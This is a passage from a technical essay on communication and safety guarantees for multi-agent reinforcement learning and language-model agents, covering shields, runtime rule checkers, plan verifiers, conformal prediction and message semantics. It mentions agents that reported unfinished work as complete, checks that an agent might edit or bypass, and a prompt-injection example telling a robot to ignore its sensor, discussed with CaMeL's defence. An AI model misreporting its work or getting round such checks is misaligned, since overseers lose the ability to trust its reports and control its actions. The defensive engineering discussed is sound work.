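The agents generally became more likely to move in the stated direction. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear because these agents already tended to go left without a message, and the formula makes effects on already likely actions look small. An action that starts at a probability of 0.5 can at most double, for a change of 1, while one that starts at 0.1 can reach a change of 9. Reporting the two probabilities separately avoids this problem. Of the four tests, this one still gives the best evidence that the words affect the receiver as a person would expect, though it covers only four directions.

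*Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication* (2020) instead calculates the pointwise mutual information between each word and each of the receiver's actions, log [p(word, action) / (p(word) p(action))]. The value is positive when the word and action occur together more often than chance would predict. Searching a log this way for words that may matter takes little compute, but a correlation doesn't show that a word caused the action.

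A stricter design would remove the hidden part of the vector by having an agent send the index of a stored sentence instead of 256 numbers. For a dataset of 2,550 sentences, the index takes only 12 bits. The log would then contain everything the receiver got. The agents could still attach a private meaning to a sentence, as in the picture game, and they couldn't say anything that wasn't in the dataset.

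### When to choose this route

The strongest reason to choose a small policy is speed, since a language model can't make the 83 decisions per second needed to balance a legged robot. Training takes little compute if a fast simulator exists. For example, LangGround's longer runs took about four hours on one computer with a 14-core processor.

If there is time for a model call between decisions, a team of ordinary language-model agents is worth testing first. In the LangGround study, three agents using an early-2024 version of GPT-4 finished the bomb task in 15.9 steps on average, while three LangGround agents needed 22.0. Language-model agents also need no retraining when someone adds a room or a new kind of bomb.

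Bandwidth affects which of the four to choose. At 83 messages per second, LangGround would use about 680 kilobits per second for each sender and GLC about 2.7. The difference hardly matters on a good wireless network, but it could determine the choice for a drone swarm or underwater robots. When the useful facts are already known and available as numbers, LMAC is probably the easiest of the four to inspect, because an engineer can read and correct the protocol before training starts.

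Human teammates need to send messages as well as read them. LAMARL's agents understand only their small vocabulary, which may be enough for a trained operator with a few fixed commands. *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*; Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a small policy respond to free-form messages, including unfamiliar phrasings, without waiting for a language model. It does this by training an encoder on logs of language-model agents.

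Nobody can read 83 sentences per second, so the interface should show a new sentence only when the message's meaning changes or when the robot is about to do something that can't be undone. Before relying on that display, a builder should run the substitution test on the messages that matter most, such as those that send B into the corridor.

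## Adding guarantees that can be proved

What a builder gains from a proof depends on the property it establishes.

| Guarantee | What it states | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A bad state never occurs | B never drives into a blocked corridor |
| Liveness | A good state eventually occurs | B eventually gets through |
| Convergence of training | Repeated updates settle on a certain kind of policy | A and B stop changing how they report and respond |
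| Bounded loss | Average reward stays within a stated distance of the best possible | The team earns at least 7 − ε per decision |

Each of these can hold without the others. A robot that never moves is safe but delivers nothing, and training can converge on a policy that causes collisions. Although a single collision disproves a safety claim, no finite log can disprove the claim that B will eventually get through, so builders usually set a deadline instead.

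### Does MARL supply guarantees?

Chen and colleagues write in their survey that theoretical results on optimality, convergence and performance bounds for MARL communication "remain scarce". This is more accurate than their earlier statement that hybrids combine natural language with the "stability and control-oriented guarantees of MARL". MARL does fit messages to reward, and the Dec-POMDP gives researchers a precise model of the task in which to prove results, but those proofs don't automatically apply to a network trained on the task.

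One obstacle is the difficulty of finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. The proof starts from the puzzle of deciding whether square tiles can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match, and turns it into a task for two agents. Each agent sees a random position in the grid and names a tile without knowing the other's position. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding their best policy means solving the puzzle.

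The number of policies also grows extremely fast. Suppose an agent acts five times, has two possible actions, and receives one of two observations between actions. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories, so it has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the time hierarchy theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. They also found that some useful classes have polynomial-time algorithms, including some in which the agents share a goal but don't affect each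 other's movements or observations. These are all worst-case results, so a specific problem can still be easy. For example, anyone can work out the best policy for the corridor by hand.

### Results about training

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that training converges in games with a single "potential" function. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, its expected return changes by the same amount as the potential. A team with a shared reward is a special case. If every agent follows its own policy gradient, the agents reach an ε-Nash policy, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. This takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples, so halving ε can require 64 times as many updates in the sampled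 case. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and stores its policy as a table, with a separate probability for each action in each state, so it does not cover neural network policies.

A Nash policy can also be poor. Suppose A always sends "blocked" and B always waits. A can't improve the result, because B ignores its messages, and B can't improve it, because the messages contain no information. This Nash policy earns 0, although the team could earn 7. The theorem doesn't cover the corridor, because B can't see the corridor's state, but the example shows that a guarantee of convergence to a Nash policy may be of little use.

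Agents that improve their policies separately can make the team worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each draw a random number whose average they control, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. With averages of −0.25 and 0.25, the expected reward is about −0.06. The first agent can increase it by raising its average, and the second by lowering its own, if the other stays put. If both move by 1, the largest step the example allows, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent instead waits for the first to move, it raises its average to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

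Kuba and colleagues prove that updating agents one at a time in this way never lowers the team's expected return. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the theory to show convergence to a set of Nash equilibria. But these proofs use exact expectations over all states, while a network in training has only estimates from samples. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) notes that gradient updates may not converge when agents have different rewards. *NePPO* (2026) proposes a new algorithm for such games but leaves convergence guarantees to future work.

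Some results concern messages directly. Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong (2023), in *RGMComm*, bound the reward that a team loses when its agents send a few fixed symbols instead of sharing everything they observe. They treat a symbol as a label for a group of observations. The loss is at most on the order of

√ε · n · Q_max,

where n is the number of agents, Q_max measures the largest action values, and ε is the average cosine distance between the action values of observations in the same group and the group's average.

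Suppose A can see a crate, a person or an empty corridor. B's values for entering and waiting are (−40, 0) if the corridor contains a crate or a person, and (10, 0) if it is empty. The values for the crate and the person have a cosine distance of 0, so A can use one word for both without loss. The values for the crate and the empty corridor have a distance of 2, the maximum, so A needs different words for them. The bound assumes that the sets of observations and actions are finite and that the agents respond to the symbols as well as possible. It also contains an unspecified constant, so a builder can use it to see how the loss scales, but not to guarantee that the team will lose at most, say, 0.5 per decision.

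Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, ask when agents can learn both what to share and how to act in a reasonable time. Even if agents share everything, the problem remains PSPACE-hard in general. For several kinds of team, their algorithms find a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The main assumptions are:

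- The agents' combined observations reveal enough about the state.
- Each agent knows what the agents that influence it knew.
- An agent decides *what kind* of information to share using only what the whole team already knows.

The last of these would let A report on the corridor every five steps but not whenever it sees a crate. Liu and colleagues show that the problem can become NP-hard without this restriction. Their model also defines a message as part of what the agent has observed or done. A can withhold an observation but can't invent one, so the theorem assumes grounding that a language model's messages may lack.

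None of these results proves that a trained network will keep B out of a blocked corridor. Chen and colleagues recommend MARL for control-critical channels because language models lack guarantees, but deep MARL policies usually lack them too. Their other recommendation, to add verification or safety layers, applies to both language models and MARL policies.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a formal rule. It doesn't need to understand the messages or the policy. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) describe the method for RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the corridor, the rule is

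always not (B is in the corridor and the corridor is blocked).

The engineer also supplies a model that lists what could happen after each action. A program then works backwards from the bad states:

W₀ = all states that satisfy the rule

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wₖ.

The program repeats the last step until the set stops shrinking. From any state that remains, at least one action is certain to keep B inside the set, and the shield permits only such actions. If B starts inside the set and the model of the environment is correct, B can never break the rule, whatever the language model writes.

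The shield considers what could happen after B enters the corridor, as well as whether the corridor is clear now. If the model allows someone to push a crate in front of B at any moment, no entry is certain to be safe, so the shield makes B wait forever. To get any deliveries, the builder has to change the environment, for example by adding a gate that keeps people out while B is inside, and include that change in the model.

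A shield for several agents has to check their joint actions, and there are almost 10 million of these for ten robots with five actions each. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) therefore also divide the environment into regions, each with its own shield.

### The corridor with a shield

Suppose a sensor at the entrance stops B whenever the corridor is occupied, and a gate keeps the corridor clear once B is inside. Without this shield, each decision B made by obeying A's messages was worth 19*a* − 12, or 7*a* − 12(1 − *a*). The second term is the loss from collisions. The shield removes it, leaving 7*a*.

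| Accuracy *a* | Value without shield | Value with shield | Decisions in which B misses a clear corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 14% |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 35% |

False "clear" reports no longer do any harm, but false "blocked" reports still lead to missed deliveries. B would now do better to ignore A and always try to enter, because it would get through whenever the corridor was clear and earn 7 per decision, whatever A's accuracy.

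Messages become useful again if B loses *d* by driving to the entrance and finding it closed. Always trying is then worth 7 − 0.3*d*, while following A is worth 7*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*)*d*. Following A is better when *a* is above 7/(7 + 0.3*d*), or about 0.82 for *d* = 5. With the shield, messages need this accuracy to save wasted trips rather than to prevent collisions.

The proof holds only if the sensor detects every obstruction. If the sensor misses 1% of obstructions and B always tries to enter, the chance of at least one collision in 100 decisions is 26%, the same as with 99% accurate reports and no shield. If the shield stays in place and B follows A's reports, which are 90% accurate, that chance falls to about 3%, provided that A's errors are independent of the sensor's. Messages can therefore still improve safety when the shield's assumptions hold only approximately.

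A shield also can't make a robot act. Suppose a second robot waits at the other end, and both have learned to let the other go first. Neither ever enters, so they never collide and the safety rule holds. A fixed priority would solve this, as long as the robot with priority eventually goes. Random attempts also work. If each robot independently tries to enter with probability 0.5 per round and the shield refuses simultaneous attempts, one gets in with probability 0.5 each round. The chance that both are still waiting after ten rounds is about 0.1%.

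### Runtime rules for language-model agents

Software agents rarely have a complete model of their environment, so most safeguards for them check individual actions against written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule by a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to run a command (the trigger) that deletes files outside its project (the condition), the harness blocks the command or asks the user (the response). The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household agents. Each check took milliseconds.

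These are measured rates, not guarantees. Enforcing a rule with ordinary code does guarantee that the agent never performs the exact action the rule describes, but it doesn't cover hazards for which no one has written a rule. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the household agents, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky actions. Checking one action at a time can also let an agent reach a position from which every remaining action breaks a rule. A shield computed from a full model prevents this.

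*ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents and uses a language model to help check an agent's actions against them. Its recall was about 90%, so it missed roughly one violation in ten. Despite the name, it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee a computed shield does. These checks must also run where the agent can't edit or bypass them.

### Plans that a verifier has to accept

A verifier checks a whole plan before the agents start. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and separate programs check it against a formal model of the task. If a check fails, the harness sends the errors back to the language model, which tries again.

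If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan, every plan the system returns is valid in the formal model. However, the system is not guaranteed to find a plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of delivery problems, but only about 10% of block-stacking problems disguised with unrelated words. Current models plan far better, so the system finds a plan more often, but the guarantee is the same.

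When the planner is weak, many of the plans that an unsound verifier accepts can be invalid. Suppose 10% of proposals are valid, and the verifier accepts all of these along with 5% of the invalid ones. It accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of proposals, and 31% of the plans it accepts are invalid. More attempts don't reduce that share. A second language model used as the verifier therefore doesn't provide the same guarantee as a program that applies the rules exactly.

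The Lean checker behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a verifier of this kind. Robot plans are harder to verify because the formal model may not match the warehouse. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of verification to agents' actions. A language model writes a policy as code, a verifier checks that code against safety conditions in advance, and a lighter monitor checks each action at run time. A person still has to confirm that the conditions express what the user wanted.

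### Asking for help with a known error rate

Sometimes nobody can write a rule for the right action, but a person could recognise it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) address such cases with KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability:

1. The builder collects N example situations and labels the right action in each.
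2. For each example, the language model gives a probability to every option on a short list. The example's score is 1 minus the probability of the right option.
3. The builder chooses an error rate ε and finds the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

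With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives "enter" 0.70, "wait" 0.25 and "take the long way round" 0.05, "enter" and "wait" remain, so B asks. If the model gives "enter" 0.9, only that option remains, so B enters.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the model is badly calibrated, more options stay in the set and the system requests help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives they tested.

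For the corridor, however, a 90% guarantee may be much too weak. B could choose correctly every time the corridor is clear but enter a third of the time when it is blocked. It would then be right in 90% of decisions, but the other 10% would all be collisions, so each decision would be worth 7 − 0.1 × 40 = 3 on average. Calibrating separately on blocked corridors would control how often B enters them, which is the more dangerous error, if the builder has enough examples.

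The guarantee also stops holding when the situations change, as on a restocking day, and it assumes that the helper gives the right answer. If B asks A instead of a person, A's error rate matters. Teams are harder because one robot's choice changes the situation for the next. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has robots choose in turn, each taking account of earlier choices. It calibrates for the success of the team's whole plan, assuming the robots can carry out the chosen actions.

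### What "tell" commits an agent to

The methods above constrain actions and plans. An older line of research tried to define what a message itself commits its sender to. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), developed in the 1990s, labels each message with a performative, a word such as "tell" or "ask-if" that states what kind of speech act it is. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, define performatives by the conditions that should hold before and after a message. In simplified form:

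| Message from A to B | Before | After B processes it |
|---|---|---|
| tell X | A believes X and knows that B wants A's view of it | B knows that A believes X |
| ask-if X | A wants to know whether B believes X, and B is ready to process the question | B knows that A wants to know |
| advertise M | A intends to process message M if B sends it | B knows that A intends this |

After A sends B a "tell" message about X, B knows only that A believes X. The definition doesn't make X true or require B to accept it, while fluent sentences tend to blur the difference between belief and fact. "Advertise" goes further by committing A to a future action. Labrou and Finin also give a grammar for conversations, which requires a "tell" that answers an "ask-if" to address the same question and carry the matching identifier.

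The usual objection is that nobody can check these conditions from outside. If A tells B that the corridor is clear, B can't check whether A believes it. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an old program inside an agent wrapper, where nothing defines when the program believes a statement. A language model poses the same problem. Its weights and prompt determine what it writes, but there is no agreed test for which statements it believes.

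Vieira and colleagues solve the problem only for agents written in the programming language AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak agent keeps an explicit list of beliefs, so checking whether it believes X means looking up X or a matching entry. Their rules define exactly how each type of message changes the receiver's list of beliefs or goals, which makes it possible to prove properties of communicating agents. What the agent then does still depends on the plans its programmer wrote, and a listed belief can be false.

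A harness could give language-model agents something similar. It might keep a record such as "corridor: clear, camera frame 1042, 10:42:07" and let A send "tell" only for facts on record. This would guarantee that the message matches the record, although a faulty camera could still make the record wrong.

### Public commitments and typed messages

Another reply to the objection is to define messages by obligations that others can observe. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (Lillis, 2012) describes this approach, called social semantics. A promise creates a commitment from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. Anyone who sees the messages can record the commitment and later check whether the debtor met it, without knowing what the debtor intended.

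In the corridor, A might promise to keep the way clear until B reports that it has left. Recording the promise lets the harness act on it, though A could still break it. If the harness locks the gate until B sends "left", keeping the promise no longer depends on A's future choices. The harness then needs a rule for what happens if B breaks down and never sends that message.

Protocols can also restrict the order of messages. Lillis surveys systems that describe a conversation as a finite-state machine, which lists the possible stages and the messages that lead from one to the next. B's request might lead to "granted" or "refused", and only "granted" to "entered". These machines are simple to check, but they can fail when both agents may send messages at the same stage and the messages cross. Lillis also notes that some agent languages ignore the formal semantics and record only that a message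 was sent or received. This is a sensible default when the sender is untrusted, because "A reported 'clear' at 10:42" remains true even if the corridor is blocked.

Current protocols for language-model agents mostly standardise the form of messages. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) gives each delegated task an identifier and a status such as "working", "input-required" or "completed". A program can reject a message with a missing field or an unknown status. But checking the format doesn't show whether an agent that reports "completed" has finished the work. Some CooperBench runs went wrong because agents reported unfinished work as complete.

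Other work verifies what a message is allowed to influence. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a program. CaMeL then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. Text from an untrusted source can fill in a value but can't add steps to the program. With this protection, the first version completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark.

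With the same design, a message from A could set the field "corridor status" to "clear" or "blocked", but a sentence telling B to ignore its sensor would have no effect. The field would accept a false "clear", so the sensor at the entrance would still have to stop B.
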